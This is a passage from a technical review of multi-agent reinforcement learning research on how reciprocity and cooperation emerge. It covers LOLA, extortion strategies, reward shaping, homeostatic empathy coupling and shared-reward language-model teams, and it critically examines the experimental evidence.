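The term also explains how LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat, even though a patient independent learner does better by forgiving refusals. A LOLA agent also accounts for what its partner would learn from being forgiven.

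### What LOLA agents learned and what they had to know

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. The game's payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, minus 2 points per round, so each agent gets −1 if both help and −2 if both refuse. A policy consists of five probabilities of helping, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

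Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged a reward of −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The reported probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81 percent for LOLA agents and 20.8 percent for naive learners. The 20.8 percent can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8.

The researchers also paired different learners with each other. The table gives the average reward of the agent in each row:

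| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner uses. The researchers also tried an agent that looks one step further by assuming its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA partner, it earned −1.17, less than an ordinary LOLA agent would have. This suggests that agents gain little by anticipating their partners in ever more elaborate ways, though the experiment covers only one game and a few related learning rules.

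The Coin Game was a harder test. In it, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. With LOLA, about 80 percent of the coins an agent picked up were its own color.

LOLA agents achieved this with access to the exact parameters of their partners' networks. When they had to estimate those parameters from their partners' actions, the share of own-color coins fell to about 60 percent. An agent also has to know how its partner's rewards depend on both agents' behavior, because the update includes V₂.

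Even with this information, a LOLA agent may be wrong about how its partner learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent unless its partner is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that it can shape the other's learning without being shaped in return. *COLA* calls this "arrogant" and notes that it may explain why LOLA agents can move away from outcomes that would be stable for ordinary learners.

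### Adapting to a partner within one episode

Other researchers avoid modeling the partner's updates by training an agent over a long period in which its partner updates many times. The agent can then discover by trial and error how its behavior affects the partner's learning. However, this requires some agents to be naive learners, which update often, and others to be meta-learners, which update slowly.

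*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can learn to cooperate without this division or any model of the partner's learning rule. The agents use recurrent neural networks that process everything that has happened so far in an episode. This memory lets an agent change its behavior during an episode while its network stays the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Training changes the network itself, but much more slowly.

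Each episode was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with donation game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1). A learning agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy made up of five probabilities of helping, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

The researchers tried two training methods, the actor-critic method A2C and one they call Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method first trains a network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies to predict an agent's actions, observations and rewards. The agent then uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its behavior toward actions that do better in the simulations. Afterward, it retrains the network on the games it has played.

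With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs with different random seeds. The researchers then removed one part of the setup at a time:

- **Partner's identity revealed:** at the start of each episode, the agent received the fixed strategy's probabilities, or a signal that its partner was a learner. The learning agents ended up defecting against each other.
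- **No fixed strategies:** the agents trained only against another learner, and again ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, the researchers also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of moves.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by building on work by Meulemans and colleagues, in which learning-aware agents first exploit naive learners and then learn to cooperate when they face each other. The explanation depends on extortion, a strategy that makes helping worthwhile for the partner but leaves the extortioner with most of the gain.

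Suppose an extortioner returns help 60 percent of the time and never helps after a refusal. If receiving help adds 2 points (b = 2) and giving it subtracts 1 (c = 1), a partner that always helps earns an average of 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 points per round, which is more than the 0 it would get by always refusing. The extortioner earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A partner that adapts to get the most reward will therefore learn to keep helping, even though the extortioner earns more.

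Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out during an episode how its partner behaved and to shift toward the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which adapted by helping more.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by helping more during an episode, and training then reinforced this behavior until the two cooperated.

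In a mixed pool, these steps can happen together. The fixed strategies give an agent a reason to keep adapting to its partner, and because it adapts, other learners can extort it. Every learner can both extort and be extorted, so they push each other toward cooperation. Early in training, agents in the mixed pool tried to extort their partners at the start of an episode, and cooperation rose later in the episode.

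The third step was less reliable with A2C. Two A2C extortioners at first moved toward cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back to defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

The ablations do not fully establish that extortion causes the cooperation. At these payoffs, an agent recovers what it gives up by helping in the next round only if its help makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to help. For a given previous move by the partner, about one random strategy in eight meets this condition. The agents may instead have learned to help partners that return help, and treated other learners the same way because they could not tell them apart. In that case, revealing the partner's identity or removing the fixed strategies would also lead to defection. The experiments with separate steps are better evidence for extortion because they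 show that adaptive agents can be extorted and that two extortioners can move each other toward cooperation.

### Why the supply chain agents needed no fixed strategies

Bakker and colleagues' supply chain agents learned to help each other even though none of the eight agents in the population followed a fixed strategy. They were independent learners, much like the A2C agents that ended up defecting when they trained only with each other.

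The most important difference is that upstream repairs benefit the helper before any other agent reciprocates, and a reciprocal exchange can develop from there. Helping in the prisoner's dilemma has no such early benefit, so the agents need some other source of partners that respond to help, in this case the fixed strategies.

The supply chain also makes it easier to respond to a partner, because an agent that follows the own-center rule doesn't have to infer whether its partner is a reciprocator, a defector or another learner. In the game that Weis and colleagues used, an agent can learn how its partner responds only from the partner's moves, and it has to remember enough of them to notice a pattern.

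Variety mattered in both studies. The supply chain agents needed experience of different centers, and the prisoner's dilemma agents needed different types of partner. One could combine the two by adding scripted partners to the supply chain, some that repair other centers and some that never do. If the trained agents then treated these partners differently even while their own centers worked, they would have learned a form of partner memory that the original training may not have produced.

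### Rewarding an agent for returning influence

An agent can also influence a partner's learning by rewarding it for helpful actions and punishing it for harmful ones. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which receive an extra reward for doing this. Reciprocators do not need to know how their partners learn, whereas LOLA assumes that partners take a simple gradient step. Zhou and colleagues argue that this assumption is often unrealistic because modern learners may adjust the learning rate for each network weight, reuse old experience, or receive bonuses for exploration.

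A Reciprocator estimates the partner's value influence, which is the effect of the partner's latest action on the Reciprocator's expected return. To do this, it compares the return it expects after that action with the average return it expects under the partner's usual policy. It estimates its own influence on the partner in the same way.

The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance. At each step, it adds the partner's influence on itself and subtracts its own influence on the partner. Its extra reward is:

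extra reward = previous balance × its current influence on the partner

If the balance is 0 and an action by the partner raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the balance becomes 2. When the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 1, it receives an extra reward of 2 × 1 = 2, and the balance falls to 1. If the partner had instead lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the balance would have been −2, and the Reciprocator would have received an extra reward of (−2) × (−1) = 2 for lowering the partner's expected return by 1. A partner that learns to increase its own reward should therefore learn to help the Reciprocator.

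In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator earned an average of −1.03 per round against a naive learner, which earned −1.06. Two naive learners playing each other earned −1.98 each. The Reciprocator therefore led the naive learner to cooperate without taking much more than an equal share. In a version of the Coin Game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points reported for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

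The method requires a lot of information. In its published form, each Reciprocator sees the full state of the world and every agent's actions and rewards. The tendency to reciprocate comes from a reward that the designers added, although in the Coin Game this reward shrank to a negligible share of the total reward as the agents learned to cooperate.

The way a Reciprocator measures influence has another drawback. A partner that always helps is doing what its usual policy predicts, so its help eventually counts as having no influence. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's extra reward faded as its naive partner became more predictable. The Reciprocator then started to exploit the partner, and the partner defected more often. The extra reward then returned and restored cooperation. The agents kept repeating this cycle instead of settling into steady cooperation.

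### Estimating the partner's gains from one's own

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require an agent to see its partner's rewards. The agent estimates an outcome's value to its partner as the value the outcome would have for the agent itself if the two swapped places.

The agent learns a value function Q(own action, partner's action) from its own rewards. It also trains a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. For a cooperative policy, it adds an estimate of the partner's value to its own:

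Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(predicted partner's action, own action)

The weight α sets how much the partner's gain counts. The second term uses the partner's predicted action in place of the agent's own. The agent also learns a defecting policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it.

In the prisoner's dilemma used in the paper, an agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Suppose α is 1 and the model predicts that the partner will defect whatever the agent does. Over one round, the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own, valuing cooperation at 0 + 4 and defection at 1 + 1, so it cooperates even though it expects to be exploited. In the experiments, an agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 points per round, while its partner, a learner trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization,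 a widely used method that limits how much each update changes the policy), earned 3.7.

The full method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, therefore switches between the two policies. The agent tracks how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would. If the total shortfall passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps and then cooperates again. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that each punishment comes after a delay and lasts a fixed time.

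A switching agent led a PPO learner to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when both agents were learning at once. Their combined reward was 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. Morri and colleagues obtained similar results in the Stag Hunt, but the gain in the Traveler's Dilemma was smaller and varied more between runs.

The agent sees its own reward, the state of the game and both agents' actions. According to the paper, it does not need the partner's reward or policy, but one of the training formulas averages over the partner's actual policy, so an agent without access to that policy would have to estimate it. Swapping places works only if the two agents have the same available actions and broadly similar incentives. Swapping still worked when the agents' payoffs had different sizes, but agents 1 and 2 on the supply chain differ much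 more than that. If agent 1 judged a repair at center 2 by what it would gain from a repair downstream, it would greatly underestimate the benefit to agent 2.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small river-cleaning world similar to Clean Up. The switching agent often used a beam that temporarily removes the other agent from play, which also stopped that agent from cleaning. The pair's combined reward was 16, compared with 18 when the agent only cooperated and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are uncertain because there were five runs and the margins of error were wide.

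### Following an action through a chain of reputations

Under indirect reciprocity, helping changes an agent's reputation, and others respond to that reputation in ways that affect the agent's later reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls tracing these effects the influence attribution problem. An agent that sees only its total reward has trouble telling which past action led others to treat it better.

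The agents play a donation game in which the donor chooses an amount between 0 and 1. The recipient then gives the donor a rating, which later donors can see. The learning agent observes how the others give and rate, and trains a model of each agent's behavior. It then replays the sequence of meetings with these models in place of the real agents.

Because the models are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in its behavior would affect its later reward. For example, suppose giving 0.1 more raises its reputation by 0.05, and three later donors each respond by giving 0.04 more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the extra gift lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and later raises it by 3 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.36. The reciprocity gradient adds up such effects over all the paths by which a gift or a rating can influence the agent's later reward. It uses the donation game's ordinary reward, with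 no bonus for cooperation.

In the main experiment, the learner had to decide how much to give and how to rate others. One of its two partners never gave, and the other gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were good. The learner reached about 99 percent of the reward that Lin and colleagues use as a reference for full cooperation. It learned to distinguish partners by reputation, whereas the standard methods settled on nearly the same action for every partner.

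Direct reciprocity contributed to this result. When each pair could meet only once in each role per episode, an agent could influence others only through reputation. Under this restriction, the learner's reward fell to 79 percent of the reference, and its ratings no longer depended on what the other agent had done.

These experiments test how well one learner adapts to a population of agents that don't learn, so it can influence how they treat it but not what they learn. It is still unknown whether reciprocity would emerge if every agent used the method. The method also needs enough public information to model both how others give and how they rate, but the supply chain has no ratings.

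### Help from a giver that the recipient cannot identify

The methods so far assume that an agent can observe what its partner does. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a case where it cannot. They named their task after the Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous peoples of the North American plains left goods for other travelers.

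Two agents move around a small grid, each with its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a reward for opening its door, and both get a larger reward if both doors are open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it so that the other can pick it up. An agent sees only its own tile and the eight around it, and a key on the floor looks the same whether another agent left it there or no agent has touched it yet, so this help is hidden from the agent that finds the key.

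An agent loses nothing by dropping a key it has already used, and both agents share the larger reward, so the task is not a social dilemma. The task is hard because an agent must learn that dropping the key contributed to a reward that arrives later, and arrives only if the other agent has learned to pick up the key and open its door.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, running each ten times. The methods included independent learners and methods designed for teams, such as QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates during training, and MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a shared critic evaluates the agents. With every method, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With several of the team methods, the agents almost completely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did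 not raise success above the random level.

When each agent could see its own previous action, only independent actor-critic agents that used a plain policy gradient learned to share the key, and their success varied a lot. The team methods and the PPO variants still failed. Remembering its own action may help an agent connect the later reward to having dropped the key, without having to see the other agent pick it up.

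The larger reward is still hard to predict because it depends on a partner whose policy is also changing. Malenfant and Richards therefore derived a correction to the policy gradient, inspired by LOLA, that accounts for how the shared reward changes as the partner's policy changes. In one version, the agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that both agents have the same best policy in this task. The agent doesn't need access to its partner for this "self-correction", but it has to know which part of its reward is individual and which is shared.

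After longer training, agents reached fairly high success with or without self-correction, provided they could see their previous action. Self-correction mainly made learning more reliable. Success varied least with it and more with two versions of LOLA that the researchers adapted to the task, even though LOLA used information about the partner's policy. This result supports self-correction for agents with interchangeable roles. It gives less reason to expect the same benefit on the supply chain, where agents at different centers need different policies and share no reward.

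Hidden help is also less of a problem in the supply chain, because a repair takes both agents at once, so the helper is nearby. The owner can see the repair, though it may not remember who helped.

Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed four agents in a larger world, a 30-by-30 grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter. Trees at the center represented the Manitokan, a shared place for leaving goods. At the end of the episode, each agent received a reward that rose steeply with the number of different kinds of berry it had collected, minus a small penalty for each step. Extra berries of the same kind added nothing to this reward, so an agent could have left them at the center for others.

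The agents dropped some berries early in training, but over 7,000 episodes they almost entirely stopped, keeping their berries and mostly staying in their own quarter of the grid. Johanson and colleagues saw a similar decline when agents in Fruit Market could drop fruit or give it away. In the berry world, an agent that leaves a berry gains only if others also leave berries at the center and it later collects them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to the long delay between a gift and any reward. They did not vary the delay, so the agents may also have failed because they rarely explored the center at the same time.

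## Care that comes from motives or from a shared reward

The agents in the berry world stopped leaving food for one another, apparently because they could not connect a gift with any later reward. Designers can solve this problem by counting the partner's welfare in the agent's own reward. The agent then gets a reward as soon as it helps, even if the partner never helps in return. But such an agent also has less reason to stop helping a partner that gives nothing back, so its care need not be reciprocal.

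### A partner's hunger as part of the agent's own need

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents whose simulated bodies have to stay fed. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its body is from the desired state, and the agent earns reward by reducing it:

reward = β(D before the step − D after the step)

The constant β only sets the scale. Under homeostatic coupling, the partner's drive counts as part of the agent's own, at half weight:

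D = D_self + 0.5 D_partner

The researchers compared four conditions:

- **None:** the agent's reward depends only on its own body, and it cannot observe its partner's energy.
- **Cognitive empathy:** the agent observes its partner's energy, but its reward still depends only on its own body.
- **Affective empathy:** the partner's drive counts in the agent's reward, but the agent cannot observe the partner's energy.
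- **Full empathy:** the agent observes its partner's energy, and the partner's drive counts in its reward.

"Empathy" here refers to what the agent observes and what its reward contains, not to a feeling.

The first of three simulated worlds imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step in which an agent gets no food, high energy has a 0.1 probability of becoming low. Low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

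The published rules are enough to work out when passing food brings more immediate reward than eating it. In the table, one unit is the reward for restoring the Possessor's energy from low to high, and w is the coupling weight.

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Reward for eating | Reward for passing | Better choice if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | −0.1w | −0.1 | Eat |
| High | Low | 0 | w − 0.1 | Pass |
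| Low | High | 1 − 0.1w | 0 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 1 | w | Eat |

When only the Partner is in need, passing restores the Partner's energy, which is worth w to the Possessor, but exposes the Possessor to a 0.1 chance of losing its own energy. The Possessor therefore gains by passing if w is greater than 0.1. Without coupling, w is 0, so eating is never worse than passing. Observing the Partner's energy cannot change that, because it does not change w.

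The results over 20 runs fit this calculation. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short whether or not they could observe the Partner's energy. Possessors with affective or full empathy kept both agents fed for long episodes, which could last up to 2,000 steps.

With affective empathy alone, the coupled Possessor passed food very often because it could not detect when the Partner needed it. With full empathy, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

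A Possessor that sees only its own energy can eat when that energy is low and pass otherwise. Under the published probabilities, it would pass on about ten steps in eleven, and the Partner would be low on fewer than 1 percent of steps. A Possessor that follows the table would pass on about one step in eleven, and the Partner would be low on about 9 percent of steps. Observing the Partner's need can therefore make the Possessor more efficient while leaving the Partner in need more often.

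### Carrying food and reading expressions

In the second world, the Possessor has to carry food to the Partner, which is trapped at the left end of a row of five positions. The food is at the right end. Delivering a meal and returning for another takes ten steps, including picking up the food and passing it on. A meal provides enough energy for 33 steps, and the Possessor needs only two steps to pick up and eat a meal itself, so keeping both agents fed would take about 12 steps in every 33. The Possessor has plenty of time to help, but again it learned to do so only with coupling.

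Yoshida and Man then removed the direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "emotional expression", five numbers that the same fixed network calculated from that agent's energy. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. This works only if both bodies express hunger in the same way.

The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95 percent intervals. Where there are two values, one is for a Possessor that observed the raw expression and the other is for a Possessor that observed the decoded energy.

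| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 or 342 ± 36 | 368 ± 31 or 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,625 ± 499 or 2,812 ± 368 | 1,125 ± 802 or 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at the desired energy level and never got any food would last 333 steps. The cognitive agents therefore appear to have given almost no food, although they could read their partner's state.

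Surprisingly, coupling through an untrained decoder also helped. Yoshida and Man suggest this may be because energy is continuous in this world. A random decoder might also happen to give higher estimates of need when the Partner is hungrier, which would fit the wide intervals, but the researchers did not test this.

### Why self-interest did not lead to rescue

In the first two worlds, the Partner can never return the help. The third is a two-dimensional field where both agents can move, collect food, eat it and pass it to each other. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that lowers its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. Unless its partner feeds it, the disabled agent's energy then falls by 0.001 per step and reaches −1 after about 300 steps, which ends the episode for both.

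This resembles the supply chain, where an owner cannot mend its own center. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. Self-interested agents did not learn to rescue each other, even though either may one day need the other. Yoshida and Man do not explain why self-interest failed here, but their published rules suggest three reasons.

Each agent has an accident only about once every 2,000 steps while both can move. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away keeps about two billionths of its value. An accident could happen sooner, but the total discounted chance of one is still only about 5 percent. In the supply chain, by contrast, a center breaks after four processed units on average.

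The survivor also loses nothing when its partner starves. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to:

β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T]

The last term equals the discounted cost of keeping the final drive D_T forever. A well-fed survivor's drive is close to 0, so ending the episode is as good for that agent as staying well fed forever. Only the agent that starves ends with a high drive. The paper mentions no separate penalty for ending the episode.

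Finally, accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from them while its partner is disabled, and rescuing the partner brings the risk back. Together, these rules give a well-fed, self-interested agent a small reason to let its partner starve.

The experiment therefore does not show that agents that need each other will help only if their drives are coupled. A better test would make accidents more common, let them happen while one agent is disabled, and let the survivor continue alone, without its only possible rescuer. If self-interested agents learned to rescue each other under those rules, coupling would be only one way to produce mutual help.

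Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) that self-preservation alone could lead to care. In their account, an agent that can die has to keep as many future options open as it can. If those options depend on other agents, it has reason to protect those agents too. They also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

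The food-sharing experiments do not refute this argument. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat death as a state that no outside reset can reverse, and they expect care to develop over long time horizons. Yoshida and Man's worlds, however, reset after each death, and the discount factor makes the agents disregard most of what happens more than a few hundred steps ahead. The argument does depend on agents needing each other enough, because an agent may also keep its own options open by restricting others. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such restriction to backfire often in open-ended environments.

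### Cutting the coupling

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested coupling by disconnecting it in a simpler agent. This agent uses a hand-written planner and does not learn. The planner simulates possible action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted internal state for the agent. The partner's distress is part of that state, weighted by λ.

In Sanyal's one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. If the agent eats its food, it ends with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. If it passes the food on, it ends with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. The agent eats if λ is below about 0.91 and passes the food if λ is higher. This threshold is much higher than the 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's first world because Sanyal's agent gives up a meal it could use itself.

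In a longer task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to its partner at the other. With coupling, it delivered the food at step 9. Sanyal then made three kinds of change:

- A sham change that left the coupling intact did not affect helping.
- Turning off the coupling reduced the share of episodes with helping from 100 percent to zero.
- Feeding the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy also ended all helping.

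As Sanyal acknowledges, the second result follows almost directly from the design, since without coupling the partner's state cannot affect the planner's choice. The result with the incorrect signal is more informative because it shows that the agent needs accurate information about its partner, not just an extra input. The consistent outcomes are only weak evidence of reliability because the tasks contain no randomness, so repeating them with 64 different seeds gave the same result every time.

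Coupling also did not always make the agent help. When moving and staying alive used little energy, the agent helped at every tested weight from 0.25 up. When they used more energy, the agent did not help at any tested weight, even 1.

Sanyal argues that coupling differs from a reward for the partner's welfare because the partner's state changes the agent's own regulation before the planner scores its options. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the coupled distress is one of the four quantities in the score, and the planner therefore counts the partner's distress against an option. In Yoshida and Man's agents, coupling is mathematically the same as adding half of the reward that the partner would earn under the same formula. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the coupling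 as a term in the reward function.

The two studies differ more in when the coupling acts. Sanyal's planner uses it for every decision, so disconnecting it changes the agent's behavior immediately. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the coupling affects behavior only through training, because the trained network does not receive the coupled drive as an input. Setting w to 0 after training would not change an agent's behavior until it resumed learning. In the first world, each pass would then lower a well-fed agent's expected immediate reward by 0.1 units, so helping should gradually disappear.

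### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner

Coupled agents respond to a partner's need, whatever that partner has done. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues instead built reciprocity into the reward. Some of their agents were ordinary selfish learners. The others, called imitators, received extra reward for keeping their helpfulness close to that of a selfish agent. The selfish agents could then learn that helping more brought them more help in return.

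This design requires a measure of helpfulness. The researchers either supplied one for each game, such as how much an agent contributes to a public resource, or had the imitator learn to estimate how much an action benefits another agent. As with the Reciprocators, the designers rewarded reciprocity directly, so the imitators did not have to discover that it would benefit them. They still had to learn how to match their partners' helpfulness in worlds where helping takes many steps. The selfish agents' response is more interesting because their reward contained nothing about helping.

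### Random preferences in training, none in the test

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* gives agents an interest in each other's rewards without rewarding reciprocity itself. At the start of each training episode, a random draw divides the agents into groups and sets how much each agent's reward counts for the others in its group. An agent placed alone in a group is purely selfish. Each agent receives only a noisy reading of who shares reward with whom, and the amount of noise differs between agents.

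The repeated prisoner's dilemma in this study is a donation game in which helping gives the partner b = 4 and takes c = 2 from the helper. If an agent gives weight t to its own payoff and 1 − t to its partner's, helping changes its reward by −2t + 4(1 − t), which is positive when t is less than two thirds. With two agents, the random draw puts them in the same group half of the time, and each then has a three-in-four chance of a weight below two thirds. Training therefore includes many partners that have reason to help even in a single round and many that don't.

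An agent that observes these weights inaccurately can learn more from what its partner does. This uncertainty encourages agents to respond to their partners' behavior, much as hidden fixed strategies did in the experiments by Weis and colleagues.

For the test, the researcher removed the shared rewards and the uncertainty, and told the agents so. The agents still mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, while agents trained on purely selfish rewards defected. The cooperative agents defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were not simply helping everyone.

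This comparison is stronger evidence of conditional help than the substitution test on the supply chain, because both partners follow fixed rules and there is no broken center to explain the difference. But it tests policies that had already finished training with shared rewards. The agents might lose their reciprocity if they kept learning in the purely selfish game, where, according to Geng and colleagues, exact tit-for-tat is not stable.

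The uncertainty had to differ between agents. When both had the same noisy information, they ended up defecting. Having some training partners use older versions of the policy was also important. When agents in the same group shared rewards equally and knew it, reciprocity never emerged. An agent that knows whether its partner is on its side has little reason to pay attention to what the partner does.

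The agents also learned from behavior they only observed. In a group of three, the researcher kept one agent out of the game until the last round. That agent then defected more often against a partner it had seen always defect than against one it had seen always cooperate, though it had never played against either.

Reciprocity of this kind can exclude others. In Oasis, a physical simulation, three agents compete for food that can keep only two alive. Selfish agents died about equally often. Agents trained with random preferences and uncertainty died less often overall, but a single agent accounted for up to 90 percent of their deaths, which suggests that the other two had formed a team and kept the third from the food.

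### Altruism and fairness

An agent that cares only about the total reward has no reason to care who does the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined concern for the other agent with a preference for equal rewards. If an agent's return is R_self and its partner's is R_other, and both are positive, the agent learns to increase:

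u = (αR_self^ρ + (1 − α)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A lower α means more weight on the partner. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values penalize inequality. (The paper says at one point that agents ignore inequality when ρ is 0, but according to the formula this happens at 1.)

In the main experiment, α was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2, so the partner's return had more than twice the weight of the agent's own. The table shows how the agent would value three ways of dividing 20 points:

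| Own return | Partner's return | Value with altruism only (ρ = 1) | Value with altruism and fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 13.2 | 10.2 |

With altruism alone, the agent would clearly prefer to give its partner nearly everything. The fairness term removes most of that preference and makes taking nearly everything for itself even less attractive.

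Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents clean a river. They made the game harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode on average.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Runs in which only one cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.31 |
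| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.12 |

With a purely shared reward, one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples. The cleaner lost nothing, because it received half of the reward for every apple. Even selfish pairs had one cleaner, probably because that agent could pick some of the apples that grew after it cleaned. This cleaner was like an agent repairing an upstream center for its own supply.

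When all cleaning attempts worked, the advantage of the combined reward was smaller, and both agents cleaned in six of ten runs. The researchers also chose α and ρ after trying several values, which may have favored their method. Evidence from Harvest, a second game where agents must avoid overharvesting, is weaker because the comparison used a single random seed.

Wei and colleagues call the result mutual cooperation, but it shows only that both agents did some of the cleaning. Their measure compares how much each agent cleaned, so like the reciprocity score S, it can be high even if neither agent responds to the other. They also note that their agents tended not to punish free riders, which makes reciprocity seem less likely. Pairing a trained agent with one that never cleans would show whether the trained agent stops cleaning.

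### One reward for a whole team

A shared reward can also lead language model agents to offer each other help. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, copies of the same model with different instructions. They communicate through a message board and work on shared files. The training covered 147 environments, with tasks such as building software and financial trading.

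All the copies share one set of network weights. At the end of a task, the training method adds up the organization's rewards and compares the sum with the totals from other attempts at the same task. It then applies the same adjustment to everything the copies wrote during the attempt, without estimating what each one contributed. A time limit makes dividing the work worthwhile.

Zarov and colleagues measured the share of runs with at least two specialists in which a specialist's written reasoning included a plan or offer to help a teammate. This share rose from 10 percent at the start of training to nearly 60 percent near the end. One specialist, for example, posted what a decompression program still needed and offered to try adding it.

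This is evidence that agents learned to offer help, but not that they learned to reciprocate. If both players in the donation game receive the sum of their payoffs, an agent that helps gains b − c whatever its partner does, or 2 points when b = 3 and c = 1. There is then no social dilemma and no reason to make help conditional on the partner's behavior. An agent that refused to help an unhelpful teammate would only lower its own reward.

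The copies share weights, so training changes all of them at once, and no separate learner could gain by accepting help and giving none. The measure also does not record whether the specialist gave the help, whether the teammate needed it, or whether the teammate had helped before.

Longer tasks may explain part of the rise. The time limit increased from two hours to just over five during training, so specialists had more time to make at least one offer. If they made offers at a constant hourly rate and used all the time available, a share of 10 percent at two hours would grow to about 23 percent at five. That would leave most of the increase unexplained, but the mix of tasks also changed. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so they cannot show how much the shared reward contributed.

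The agents became less cooperative during training in a public goods game that was not part of that training. At step 100, they contributed an average of 81 percent of what they had, but near the end of training at step 200, they contributed 50 to 53 percent. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. The model therefore still responded to incentives in games where agents' interests conflicted, and its habit of offering help to teammates did not carry over reliably.

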